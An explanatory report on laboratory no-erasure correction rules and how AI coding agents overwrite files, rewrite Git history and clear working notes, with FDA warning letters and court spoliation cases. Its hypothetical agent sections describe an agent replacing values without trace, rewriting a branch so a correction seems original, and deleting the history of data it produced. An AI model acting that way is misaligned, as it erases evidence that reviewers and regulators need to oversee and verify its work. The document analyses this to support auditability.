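# No-erasure correction rules and AI agents that overwrite files, histories and working notes

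## How a laboratory corrects an entry and how an AI agent changes its files

A no-erasure correction leaves the original entry readable and adds the new entry, the reason, the person responsible and the date. Laboratories that may have to prove their results to a regulator or a court correct their records this way. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as file editors and command shells. They usually make corrections by replacing the old text with new text. This can destroy evidence, depending on what the agent replaced and whether a copy exists elsewhere.

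### A correction on paper

An analyst weighs out a powder. The balance prints 10.24 g, but she writes 10.42 g in her notebook. The next morning she notices the mistake. She draws a single line through 10.42, writes 10.24 beside it, and adds the note "digits transposed, checked against balance printout", her initials and that day's date.

Somebody who opens the notebook two years later can use all of these marks. Suppose a concentration elsewhere in the study is 1.8 per cent too high. Because the struck figure is still readable, the reader can work out that somebody calculated the concentration from 10.42. The old figure also lets the reader test the stated reason, that two digits were swapped. Swapping two digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine in units of the last decimal place. The difference here is 18 hundredths, which fits the explanation. A struck figure of 10.40 would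 not fit, because the difference would be 16 hundredths.

The date shows which calculations were made before the correction and which were made after, so it has to be the date of the correction, not of the error, as Desilva specifies in *Good Documentation Practices (GDP)*, a training presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration. The initials identify the person to ask, and Desilva says that the person who made the mistake should correct it. The reason directs a reader to the balance printout, which the analyst did not write. Where a balance only prints its readings, *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK medicines regulator MHRA, treats the printout as the raw data. PIC/S (2021), an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, expects the person who made such a printout to sign and date it, note the sample on it and attach it to the testing record.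 The notebook figure is therefore a copy, and a reader can check the printout to see which weight is right instead of relying on the analyst's word.

Correction fluid would leave 10.24 on a white patch. A later reader might see that something had changed, but could not tell whether somebody had fixed a slip of the pen or altered a weight to bring a batch within its limits. The wrong concentration would still be in the study, with nothing to explain it. Indiana University's advice on notebooks rules out liquid paper and tells researchers to cross out an error so that readers can still see what it was. A student manual from WebAssign gives a more everyday reason for using a single line, which is that the student may have second thoughts and need the number again.

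When there is no room beside an entry, Desilva's slides have the analyst strike it, put a circled numeral beside it, and write the correction, reason, initials and date next to the same numeral elsewhere on the page. The explanation can be separate from the entry as long as a mark connects the two. Computer systems usually keep the current value in one place and an audit trail, a time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted each entry, in another. Desilva accepts this if a reader can retrieve the history and view it as part of the current record. Software without that connection can hide changes. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), a post on the regulator's inspection blog, uses the term "electronic correction fluid" for annotation tools that can alter the appearance of a report, sometimes with no visible audit trail and without the company knowing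 that they are on.

### ALCOA+

Inspectors judge records by the attributes known as ALCOA+. A record should be attributable (a reader can tell who or what made it, and when), legible, contemporaneous (written as the work happens), original (the first capture of the information) and accurate. The plus adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, although MHRA has the same expectations whichever version of the acronym people use. Its guide gives the example of the figure 3.5, which means little without the substance, batch, unit, analyst's name and date.

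The correction rule serves some of these attributes more than others. PIC/S discusses corrections under "attributable", where it expects a reader to be able to find out who made a change, when, and why. The struck 10.42 must stay readable for the record to be legible and original, and also for it to be complete, which PIC/S defines as including all the information critical to recreating an event. Whether the record is enduring and available depends more on the ink and the archive than on how the analyst corrects it, and the rule has little to do with consistency. Accuracy is the reason for correcting at all, but correction fluid would satisfy it just as well, because the page would then show the right weight. A single line through the old figure leaves it readable alongside the new one, so the page is both accurate and original.

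Some versions of the list, called ALCOA++, add a tenth attribute, traceable. In *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology*, Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues (2026) write that agents that help report drug-safety studies may have to meet ALCOA++ wherever Good Laboratory Practice applies. They want audit trails that log what the agents decide and produce. Their paper grew out of a closed round table hosted by Histofy, an AI company, in June 2025. It is evidence of what people in the field expect rather than of any regulator's decision.

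### What an agent is and what it stores

The model in an agent only produces text. A program around it, the harness, executes its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request with instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message for the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Often the main product is the files the agent has written or edited, and the closing message is little more than a notice that it has finished.

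Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical run in which the company's coding agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Correcting earlier work is an ordinary part of this cycle, so an agent may have overwritten its first attempt several times before a person looks at anything.

The session transcript is the stored sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Claude Code writes one to a plain text file on the user's machine. The conversation that the harness sends to the model begins with much the same contents, but the two are separate, and a change to one need not change the other. In Codex, each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the previous one. If the user changes the permissions or the working directory partway through, Codex where possible adds a message about the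 change and leaves the earlier message alone. OpenAI designed it this way to save computation, which it can reuse only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. For a time, the conversation behaves like an append-only record, which grows without losing anything. Under Idaho National Laboratory's *Proper Use and Maintenance of Laboratory Notebooks*, a template procedure for universities, researchers do nearly the same. They record alterations to an earlier entry as new entries, with the current date and a cross-reference.

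That ends when the conversation nears the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness then replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter summary so that work can continue, a step called compaction. In Bolin's account, the replacement includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation but that a user cannot read. Claude Code's summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets, though Anthropic warns that it may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A reviewer who has only the compacted conversation does not have the full exchange, although a transcript on disk may still hold it.

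Working notes are the files or memory entries where an agent keeps plans, intermediate findings and progress for its own use. Claude Code saves what it has learned about a project to a memory file and loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB at the start of each session, so there is a practical reason to keep the file short. Codex has a tool for updating its task plan that requires the new plan but makes an explanation optional.

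Idaho National Laboratory separates the controlled notebook from the researcher's private journal. The journal may hold personal notes about a project but should not record data, original designs or experimental processes. An AI agent's notes can mix both kinds of content in one file.

### The parts of Git that matter here

Coding agents commonly work in folders under Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. *What is Git* explains that editing a working file, the ordinary copy on disk, only makes it "modified". The new content is safely stored in Git's local database once somebody has marked the file for inclusion in the next commit and made that commit.

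A commit is a snapshot, or stored copy, of the files at one moment. According to Zulip's *How Git is different*, it also includes an author and a committer, each with a date, the identifiers of any commits it follows, and a log message. A branch is a named pointer to a commit and moves forward with each new commit. Every working copy of a project contains its own repository, so a team will usually have a remote copy on a server, which holds only what its members have sent there. The reflog is Git's list of the commits a branch has pointed to. Its entries expire, and they stay on the machine where the branch moved.

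Suppose somebody corrects the weight in a data file and commits the change. The earlier commit contains 10.42 and the new one contains 10.24. The new commit also records a name and a date and has space for a reason, so it has a place for everything in the paper correction. But Git accepts "fix" as a log message, and the name may not show that an agent made the commit. Claude Code can add a line that credits the agent as co-author, but a setting removes that line, and the commit may then carry only the name of the person whose machine it was. If the agent makes a mistake and corrects it between two commits, the mistake never enters Git's history.

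### What an agent replaces

An agent can replace files, version-control history, generated outputs and its own working notes. In the weighing example, suppose an agent has to copy the printed weights into a table, calculate concentrations and write a short report. It makes the same mistake as the analyst and discovers it an hour later.

The agent edits the table, replacing 10.42 with 10.24, and nothing in the file shows the earlier value. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a filesystem that takes a snapshot after each of an agent's commands, so that the earlier table could be restored. An ordinary folder keeps no such snapshots.

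Next the agent reruns the calculation and saves the new concentrations under the old file name, overwriting the old ones. If the wrong table and the calculation script both survive, anyone can rerun the script on that table to recover the wrong concentrations. But if a language model wrote the output, a second run may produce different text, so the first version is lost unless a copy was stored.

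If the agent has already committed the table with the wrong weight, it can add a second commit with the right one, which is similar to crossing out a paper entry with a single line. It can also rewrite the version-control history so that the branch shows the right weight from the start. Whether the old commit survives, and for how long, then depends on the reflog and any remote copy.

The agent had written in its working notes that one concentration looked high and that the weight needed rechecking. The task is now finished, so it clears the notes, which may hold its only record of why it rechecked the weight.

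### Three questions to keep apart

A laboratory's correction or an AI agent's edit may preserve the old content, leave the change visible to a reviewer, or record the reason for it, but doing one of these does not imply doing the others.

Correction fluid destroys the old figure and leaves a visible patch, whereas an overwritten file often leaves the old figure recoverable but shows no sign of the change. Claude Code copies a file's contents before editing it, so 10.42 may well exist in a snapshot, but a colleague who opens the table finds 10.24 and has no reason to look for an earlier value. The snapshot can be used to undo the change, but it does little to help reviewers check the change if they don't know it exists. Desilva's condition for audit trails, that a reader can view the history as part of the current record, addresses this problem.

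A correction can follow the rules and still omit the reason. Idaho National Laboratory's instruction for corrections calls for a single line, initials and a date, but does not mention a reason. A researcher who follows it exactly can leave the next reader with two legible weights and no explanation of why the second is better. In the opposite case, an agent overwrites the table without keeping a copy, then says in its closing message that it fixed a transposed weight. The explanation may be true, but nobody can use arithmetic to check it without the old figure.

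An agent's reasons are also harder to access than an analyst's. The fullest account of why a model made an edit may be in the reasoning it produced before the tool call. Bolin shows that Codex stores this reasoning as a readable summary alongside encrypted content that OpenAI's servers can decrypt but the user cannot. A short reason that names its evidence, as the analyst's did, would be more useful to a reviewer, who can check it against the printout.

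## What the correction rules say and what they allow to be discarded

The US correction rule for drug-safety studies is section 58.130(e) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR). It is part of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s Good Laboratory Practice regulations, which date from 1978. They cover nonclinical studies, the tests in animals or glassware that a company submits to show that a product is safe. FindLaw's *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study* (2025) reproduces the text.

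The paragraph covers handwritten entries and automated data collection in nearly the same words. A person who writes an entry by hand must use ink, date the entry that day, and sign or initial it. Anyone who changes it later must leave the original unobscured, give a reason, and date and sign the change when making it. In an automated system, the laboratory must identify the person responsible for each input when it is made. A change to an automated entry must also leave the original unobscured, give a reason, be dated, and identify the person responsible.

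Section 58.130(e) has no exception for values written by a program, so a laboratory cannot treat no-erasure correction as a custom that applies only to paper notebooks. An AI agent may make a correction, but the section is written on the assumption that a person is responsible for each change. On an ordinary reading, the laboratory would still have to name that person.

In FDA's training slides, Desilva allows a laboratory to use codes for its reasons if each code explains the change clearly, and lists as a common error an explanation that leaves out how somebody confirmed the correct value. Changing a record after a reviewer has signed it invalidates the signature, so somebody has to review and sign it again. This applies when an agent tidies an approved table, even if every change is correct.

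### Audit trails and file versions

Part 11 of the same title sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records in place of paper. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records the date and time when operators create, modify or delete a record. Changes to a record must not obscure earlier information. The laboratory must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let FDA inspect and copy it.

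Section 11.10(e) does not mention a reason for a change, but a laboratory running a nonclinical study on computers must still give one because the older section 58.130(e) continues to apply. In 2003 guidance, FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement but still expected companies to meet the underlying record-keeping rules, such as section 58.130(e).

The OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which allow countries to accept one another's safety data, closely resemble the American rule. Under the Principles, anyone who changes raw data should leave the previous entry visible, give the reason, and date and sign the change. Computer systems should always keep an audit trail that shows every change and who made it, without obscuring the original data.

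The wording of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, fits computer files more easily. Clause 7.5.2 requires a laboratory to be able to trace amendments to previous versions or to the original observations. The laboratory must keep both the original and the amended data and files, with the date, an indication of what changed and the people responsible. It could comply without recording the reason for a change, by keeping two versions of a table and a note of who changed which cell and when.

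MHRA's 2018 guidance is the strictest on who controls the audit trail. Users should not be able to amend the trail or switch it off. If an administrator does either, the system should retain a record of that action, and people with a direct interest in the data should not have administrator rights. A coding agent commonly runs with the permissions of the person who started it. If that person is the machine's administrator, the agent can both produce the data and delete the data's history, a combination the guidance is meant to prevent.

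### European manufacturing rules in late 2026

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines covers documentation in Chapter 4 and computerised systems in Annex 11, both from 2011. Under Chapter 4, a person who alters an entry should sign and date the alteration, leave the original readable and, where appropriate, record the reason. Under Annex 11, a risk assessment determines whether a system needs an audit trail, but the reason for changing or deleting data relevant to good manufacturing practice should always be documented.

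Regulators are replacing both texts. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) invited comments on the drafts between 7 July and 7 October 2025. The draft Chapter 4 would require documentation in every form, including images, video and audio, to remain complete and readable throughout its life. The draft Annex 11 would strengthen controls on audit trails.

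The revisions of Chapter 4 and Annex 11 were still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. In April, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), the drafters had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4 but had only classified the roughly 2,900 comments on Annex 11. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending both final texts to the European Commission. PIC/S brought a revised guide into force on 24 September, but the revision concerned reference and retention samples. Its announcements up to 12 November do not mention adoption of the new Chapter 4 or Annex 11, so the 2011 versions appear to remain in force.

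A proposed Annex 22 on artificial intelligence could matter more for agents than either revision. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Paris reports that many commenters opposed banning particular technologies outright, and that the agency planned a workshop for June 2026 on a risk-based alternative. If the final version keeps the exclusion, an agent based on a language model probably could not correct critical manufacturing records, even if it preserved the old entries.

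Makers of veterinary medicines already have separate rules under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025), which has applied since 16 July 2026. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that requirements that guidance used to express as "should" are now directly applicable law, with annexes on subjects including computerised systems and data integrity.

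### The same rule in bookkeeping

Section 239(3) of the German Commercial Code similarly forbids merchants to alter an entry in a way that makes its original content impossible to determine. It also forbids alterations that leave it unclear whether they were made at the outset or later. Section 239(4) extends these requirements to books kept on electronic media.

An agent that keeps a company's accounts in a Git repository might rewrite the branch so that a corrected figure seems to have been there from the beginning. Even if the old commit survives somewhere, someone reading the branch cannot tell that the figure is a later correction. The German rule prohibits this uncertainty about timing, whether or not the original entry survives.

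The texts compare as follows.

| Text | Must the original survive? | Reason | Person | Date | Who may switch off the audit trail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 58.130(e) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No provision on audit trails |
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Yes | No mention | Implied by "operator entries" | Date and time | No named person; the trail must be secure and independent |
| OECD Principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No named person; systems should always retain the trail |
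| ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.5.2 | Yes, both data and files | No mention | Yes | Yes | No provision on audit trails |
| MHRA guidance, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Date and time | Administrators only, leaving a record |
| EU Chapter 4 and Annex 11, 2011 | Yes, under Chapter 4 | Where appropriate; always for changes to relevant computer data | Yes, under Chapter 4 | Yes, under Chapter 4 | No provision; a risk assessment decides whether a trail is necessary |
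| German Commercial Code, section 239(3) | Yes | No mention | No mention | Later changes must be recognisable as such | No provision on audit trails |

The seven rules differ in legal force. The two American sections and the German one are law. The OECD Principles bind laboratories through national legislation, and ISO/IEC 17025 binds laboratories that seek accreditation or promise a customer that they will follow it. The British guidance and the EU guide set out what inspectors expect. All seven require the original content to be kept, including the three that do not mention a reason for the correction.

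### What counts as raw data

No laboratory keeps every mark its staff make, and the American regulations use the term "raw data" to identify what must be archived. Section 58.3(k) defines raw data as worksheets, records, memoranda, notes or exact copies of them that result from original observations and activities in the study and are necessary to reconstruct and evaluate its report. The correction rule in section 58.130(e) is slightly broader, covering "all data" generated during the study, although Desilva paraphrases this as all raw data.

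FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) applies the definition of raw data to the notes a pathologist takes while examining tissue under a microscope. The notes record original observations, but FDA decided that they were not raw data because nobody needs them to reconstruct the report. The laboratory has to keep the slides, tissues and blocks, so a second pathologist can check the findings against the same material. FDA also observed that interim notes change often as the pathologist refines the diagnosis. Only the signed and dated report counts as raw data for this part of the study.

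This treatment of the pathologist's notes is the closest the regulations come to permitting an AI agent to discard its drafts. The laboratory can do without the intermediate versions only if it keeps the slides and somebody else can repeat the interpretation. An agent's successive summaries of a fixed set of documents are similar to the pathologist's notes, but its record of what a web page contained on a particular afternoon is not, because the page may since have changed.

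The weakness in this reasoning is that a second pathologist can establish whether the final diagnosis is sound, but cannot discover that the first pathologist changed an earlier diagnosis after talking to the sponsor. FDA accepted that loss, but someone who wants to know whether an agent changed its conclusion under pressure from a user needs the discarded versions, even if the final answer can be checked against the sources.

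Some records that look like housekeeping must be kept. FDA treats the master schedule, a list of a laboratory's studies and their directors, as raw data because a reader needs it to reconstruct who was in charge. During inspections, equipment maintenance records have allowed FDA to work out exactly when an instrument was malfunctioning and disregard its data for that period while keeping the rest of the study. A record of which agent and script version wrote each file could serve the same purpose.

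A retyped copy cannot replace its source. Three commenters asked FDA to accept verified computer entries in place of handwritten sheets, and it refused. People who type in data often do not know the conditions under which the data were collected, and may not understand the notes on the sheet. An exact copy is acceptable, and Desilva describes how the person who makes a photocopy confirms that it is true and exact, then initials and dates it. By the same reasoning, a table that an agent transcribes from a notebook page cannot replace the page.

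The exception for the pathologist's notes may not hold outside the United States. The OECD's definition of raw data covers original records and documentation resulting from a study's observations and activities, without requiring that they be necessary for reconstruction, so on its face it includes more. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to record original observations, data and calculations when they make them, which makes it harder to discard a scratch calculation behind a reported result. Under the American definition, a laboratory could argue that anyone can repeat the calculation from the retained figures. That argument fails if the calculation was the reason for excluding a measurement and nobody recorded the reason elsewhere.

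### When a note becomes a record

Under FDA's *Questions and Answers* (1981), a card on an animal's cage is not raw data if it carries only an animal number, a study number, dates and a cage number. If somebody writes even one original observation on the cards, such as a remark about a sick animal, the laboratory must save all of them.

An agent's notes file can change status in the same way. While it lists only steps still to do, it resembles the blank card. Once the agent adds that sample 7 was cloudy in the photograph, or that a weight disagrees with the balance printout, the file contains an observation. If that observation is recorded nowhere else and the report depends on it, clearing the file destroys raw data under the American definition. The laboratory could avoid this by having the agent write observations to a controlled record and keep only plans in its notes, much as Idaho National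 Laboratory separates the official notebook from the private journal.

A draft also becomes a record when it is signed. FDA regards a final report as official once the study director has signed and dated it, and after that even changes that reviewers request need a formal amendment. The regulations don't require unsigned drafts to be kept, so an agent could regenerate a report several times before signature and keep only the last version, as long as the earlier ones contained no observations that weren't recorded elsewhere. Similarly, once the study director has signed the protocol, the written plan for the study, every change to it needs a documented reason. The 1981 answers allow an amendment to be written shortly after the change, and allow a one-off departure, such as weighing animals on a different day, to be recorded only in the raw data and the final report.

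On a computer, data can also be changed before anyone saves them. MHRA's 2018 guidance allows a system to hold an operation temporarily, with no audit trail entry, until the user saves it. If somebody types 10.42 and changes it to 10.24 before saving, the audit trail will not show the change. To limit this, the guidance says systems should record critical steps as they happen. FDA's 2018 guidance for drug manufacturers rejects writing data on paper that the laboratory will discard after copying them into a notebook, and storing electronic data where somebody could manipulate them without creating a permanent record.

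An agent working under Git has a similar unsaved period between commits, and the agent usually decides how long it lasts. A laboratory that relies on commits as its only record of corrections could eliminate most of this period by saving a version after every write to a data file.

### What applies to AI agents as such

All of these rules apply to an agent through the records it handles. The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or act as safety components in regulated products. An agent that copies weights into a table and calculates concentrations would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

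Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it reaches the market and supervise its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to retain the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

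These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety legislation covers.

A more detailed, voluntary standard for agents came from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, where researchers, AI companies and government institutes agreed on ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One principle is auditability, which means that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. FDA expects less of a pathologist, who may discard an abandoned diagnosis. Deployers should protect the logs and make tampering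 evident.

### Why a log may not contain the old entry

A logging duty and a correction rule protect different information. Suppose an agent replaces 10.42 with 10.24 in the table of weights, and its log records only a successful write to the file at 14:02. A reviewer can reconstruct the sequence of actions but cannot recover the old weight. Article 12 requires a system to record events, but its wording does not require anyone to keep the earlier contents of a file the system changed. Under section 58.130(e), the same log would be inadequate unless the original entry survived somewhere a reader could find it.

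A more detailed log may happen to contain the old entry. If the agent made the correction with a find-and-replace tool and the log includes the parameters, it contains both the old and new numbers. If the agent ran a script that rebuilt the whole table, the log may contain only the command. The auditability principle would produce this more detailed kind of log, but the log would preserve replaced content only where that content passed through a tool call or its result. Another of the Singapore principles comes closer to preserving old versions, since it recommends checkpoints of an agent's memory. The checkpoints are meant to let an operator restore corrupted memory, and the principle sets no period for keeping them.

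The rules also differ in how long the evidence must be kept. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, so they could delete them while a safety study was still running if no other rule required them for longer. Section 11.10(e) requires an audit trail to be kept at least as long as the record it describes, so a laboratory that must keep a recorded weight for years must also keep the history of changes to it.

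## What inspectors and courts have treated as destroyed evidence

FDA sends a company a warning letter when an inspection has found significant violations and the company's reply has not satisfied the agency. The letter sets out FDA's position, not a court's finding, but it describes the particular files and pages that were lost and explains why FDA objected. The letters below enforce the manufacturing rules in 21 CFR part 211, which require laboratory records to include complete data from all the tests that show a drug meets its specification. They do not enforce section 58.130(e), the correction rule for safety studies.

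### Deleted files and unreported runs

FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) concerns an Illinois drug manufacturer whose analysts used chromatography to separate samples into their components and measure each one. In October 2025, investigators found several deleted sequences (files that define a series of runs) in a recycle bin. Some belonged to stability tests, which check that a medicine stays within its limits until it expires. The analysts had administrator rights and could modify or delete data.

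The deleted files were still in the recycle bin. Ava blamed an employee who had broken company procedure and a software update that had let users bypass access restrictions. FDA found the reply inadequate because Ava had not assessed its other documentation systems or explained how managers would check that the fixes worked, and restoring the files would not have addressed either problem.

Ava's analysts also ran "trial injections" of real product samples before the official run. In one case, the trial results fell outside the specification. The analyst repeated the injections from a different position in the instrument and reported only the passing result. The trial plots survived, but the laboratory notebook did not show how the analyst had prepared the samples.

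Under Ava's written procedure, a trial injection was for information only and not part of the raw data. FDA replied that a laboratory must retain and review all data from the analysis of product samples. Calling an injection a trial therefore does not allow a laboratory to discard the result. FDA objected even where the trial and the repeat had both passed, because the analyst had reported the more favourable figure.

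### Retests that replaced failures

FDA's *Fareva Amboise* (2026) describes similar selective record-keeping at a French factory that fills sterile medicines. The factory's particle counters had recorded several breaches of the limit for the cleanest zone, where vials stand open, and the failing counts were still in their memory. But the batch records contained only later retests that met the limit, and Fareva could not find printouts of the failures. FDA objected that the batch records showed neither the failures nor the required responses, such as alerting operators or cleaning the area.

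A second particle count measures different air, so unlike the balance printout in the weighing example, it cannot show that the first count was wrong. Fareva's batch records gave no reason to think that its first counts were wrong.

A vendor's calibration work had deleted all data recorded before it, and Fareva had no backup. FDA treated the missing backup as a violation without suggesting that the vendor had meant to hide anything.

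FDA can still object when a laboratory keeps its failed results but has a poor reason for rejecting them. In FDA's *Auriga Research Pvt. Ltd* (2026), a sample at an Indian contract laboratory failed an initial test, a further test of a possible cause, and five repeats. Auriga invalidated all the results, blaming a weighing error and an insufficiently saturated electrode. FDA could see the old results and Auriga's explanation, but found no scientific justification for that explanation. FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it passes and then disregarding the failures.

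### Discarded originals and an unexplained revision

When FDA investigators arrived at Tentamus India, a contract laboratory in Hyderabad, in August 2025, they saw the company trying to remove two large garbage bags. According to FDA's *Tentamus India Private Limited* (2026), the bags held torn chromatography results, lists of unidentified numbers, and spreadsheets from a study meant to show that a test method was reliable. The study's official record contained only handwritten values. Without the pages in the bags, no one could check whether staff had copied those values correctly or had chosen among several.

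Tentamus's own procedure required staff to file faulty printouts with the original data and a justification. The company answered that the documents did not concern drugs meant for the United States. FDA rejected this argument because the laboratory used the same procedures and equipment for all the products it tested.

Staff had also recorded observations, results and changes to methods in personal diaries, and Tentamus had no procedure for controlling or retaining them. The diaries are the closest equivalent in these letters to an AI agent's working notes.

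The same laboratory, Tentamus, tested a sample for microbes in August 2023 and reported in September that the colonies were too numerous to count. It later issued two revised reports, for the same sample and test date, that gave a passing count. Both the failing and the passing results survived. FDA objected because Tentamus had no investigation or document to justify the change. Tentamus said its customer had told it not to investigate, but FDA held that the laboratory had to investigate regardless of a customer's instructions.

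### An audit trail that nobody switched on

ECA Academy's *Equipment Qualification, Computer System Validation and Audit Trail* (2026) reports on a letter that FDA sent to the Mexican company Laboratorios Jaloma on 22 May 2026. Jaloma had not activated the audit trail on its gas chromatograph. Several data files were missing from the computer, file creation and modification details were inaccurate, and the company had no backup.

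Jaloma promised to buy new software and introduce audit trails and regular backups. FDA also wanted an assessment of what the lost data meant, and an explanation of how anyone could trace files with wrong timestamps and no audit trail. New software would protect later files, but Jaloma could not use it to answer those questions about the existing ones.

An older letter quoted in Ofni Systems' *No Audit Trail Function Was Enabled* describes another company where analysts could delete results from a folder named "Test", which had no audit trail. After files were deleted, the company could not establish what kinds of injections analysts had made, who had made them, or when the deletions happened.

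### FDA's letter about AI agents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic products, told FDA that it had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA objected that the company had failed to review what the agents wrote, but did not allege that they had erased anything. Purolea had also distributed products without validating its manufacturing process, and said the AI agent had never told it that validation was legally required.

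According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), FDA's earlier letters about AI focused on whether an AI system was a medical device. The Purolea letter is about records an agent produced. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an agent that it uses for manufacturing compliance. FDA did not discuss corrections, but a person reviewing an agent's rewrite of a cleared document would need the earlier text to see what had changed.

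### How Rule 37(e) works

American federal courts approach lost records differently. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since 1 December 2015, covers electronically stored information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost. A court applying the rule asks four questions in order.

1. **Did the party have a duty to preserve the information?** Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that the duty comes from existing case law, not from the rule itself. It applies once a party should be anticipating litigation. If nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit when a company deleted a file, Rule 37(e) provides no sanction for the deletion.

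2. **Did the party take reasonable steps?** The committee that drafted the rule did not require perfection, as JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation* notes. The previous version largely protected parties that lost information through the "routine, good faith operation" of a computer system. The marked-up text from e-Discovery Team shows that the amendment removed this sentence, so automatic deletion no longer has a protection of its own.

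3. **Can the party restore the information, or can additional discovery replace it?** Discovery is the process by which the parties obtain evidence from each other and from third parties. If a backup or a recipient's copy supplies the missing information, the court cannot order measures under Rule 37(e).

4. **Did the loss cause prejudice, or did the party intend it?** Prejudice here means harm to the other side's ability to present its case. Where the court finds it, Taft's *The Purpose of Proposed Rule 37(e)* explains, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". Harsher measures require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information in the litigation. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

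The requirement of intent settled a disagreement among federal appeals courts. According to the *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several of them had allowed a jury to draw an unfavourable conclusion from negligent destruction. The amendment ended this for electronic information but did not change the law on physical evidence. Ward and Smith's *Spoiler Alert* notes that some courts may therefore apply different standards to an electronic document and its paper copy. A jury could then be allowed to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company carelessly destroyed a paper worksheet, but not if it carelessly deleted a spreadsheet with the same figures.

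### Decisions about AI conversations

National Law Review's *AI Chats Are Discoverable* reports that courts have begun to treat conversations with chatbots like emails and other electronic records, which a party must take reasonable steps to preserve once it anticipates litigation.

The largest dispute concerns OpenAI, which newspapers and authors have sued for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Twigger, who hosts a podcast on electronic evidence, explains that the order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy regulation required it. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) concludes from the order that following a normal retention policy is no excuse once the duty to preserve applies. However, the order was a precaution and did not find that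 OpenAI had violated Rule 37(e).

Wang ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to hand over millions of the logs as evidence, with references to users anonymised, according to K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026). The news organisations have since asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI destroyed millions of chat histories. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", Crane-Newman reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*, which she wrote for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs.

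In May 2026, a federal court in Alabama sanctioned a lawyer in *Miller v. Regions Bank* for deleting his ChatGPT account logs. The sanctions included a suspension. Exterro's *Digital Cover-Up Triggers Career-Altering Sanctions for Deleting ChatGPT Account Logs* reports that he deleted the logs to conceal that his legal citations were fake, and contrasts the case with the leniency that courts often show to lawyers who admit a mistake made with technology.

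In a Delaware case, the video game company Krafton had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and owed its former shareholders up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. Mondaq's *A Video Game Lawsuit* says Krafton's chief executive asked a chatbot for a way to avoid the payment. Krafton then closely followed the chatbot's suggestions, including by dismissing the studio's leaders. The court relied on the conversation in finding that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. The chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted AI chat logs, according to Cooley's *Yes, Your CEO’s AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)*, but enough of his exchanges survived for the judge to quote them in detail.

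None of these decisions concerns an AI agent that overwrote a file. Their reasoning probably applies to an agent's session transcript, because that is also a stored exchange with a model.

### When a copy survives

The two tests differ most clearly when someone deletes a file but the information still exists elsewhere. One company told FDA that the files deleted from a desktop were working copies and the originals were still in its database. ECA Academy's *FDA issues Warning Letter due to severe Violations of Data Integrity* reports that FDA found this answer inadequate because the company had not reviewed its past data to assess the possible effects.

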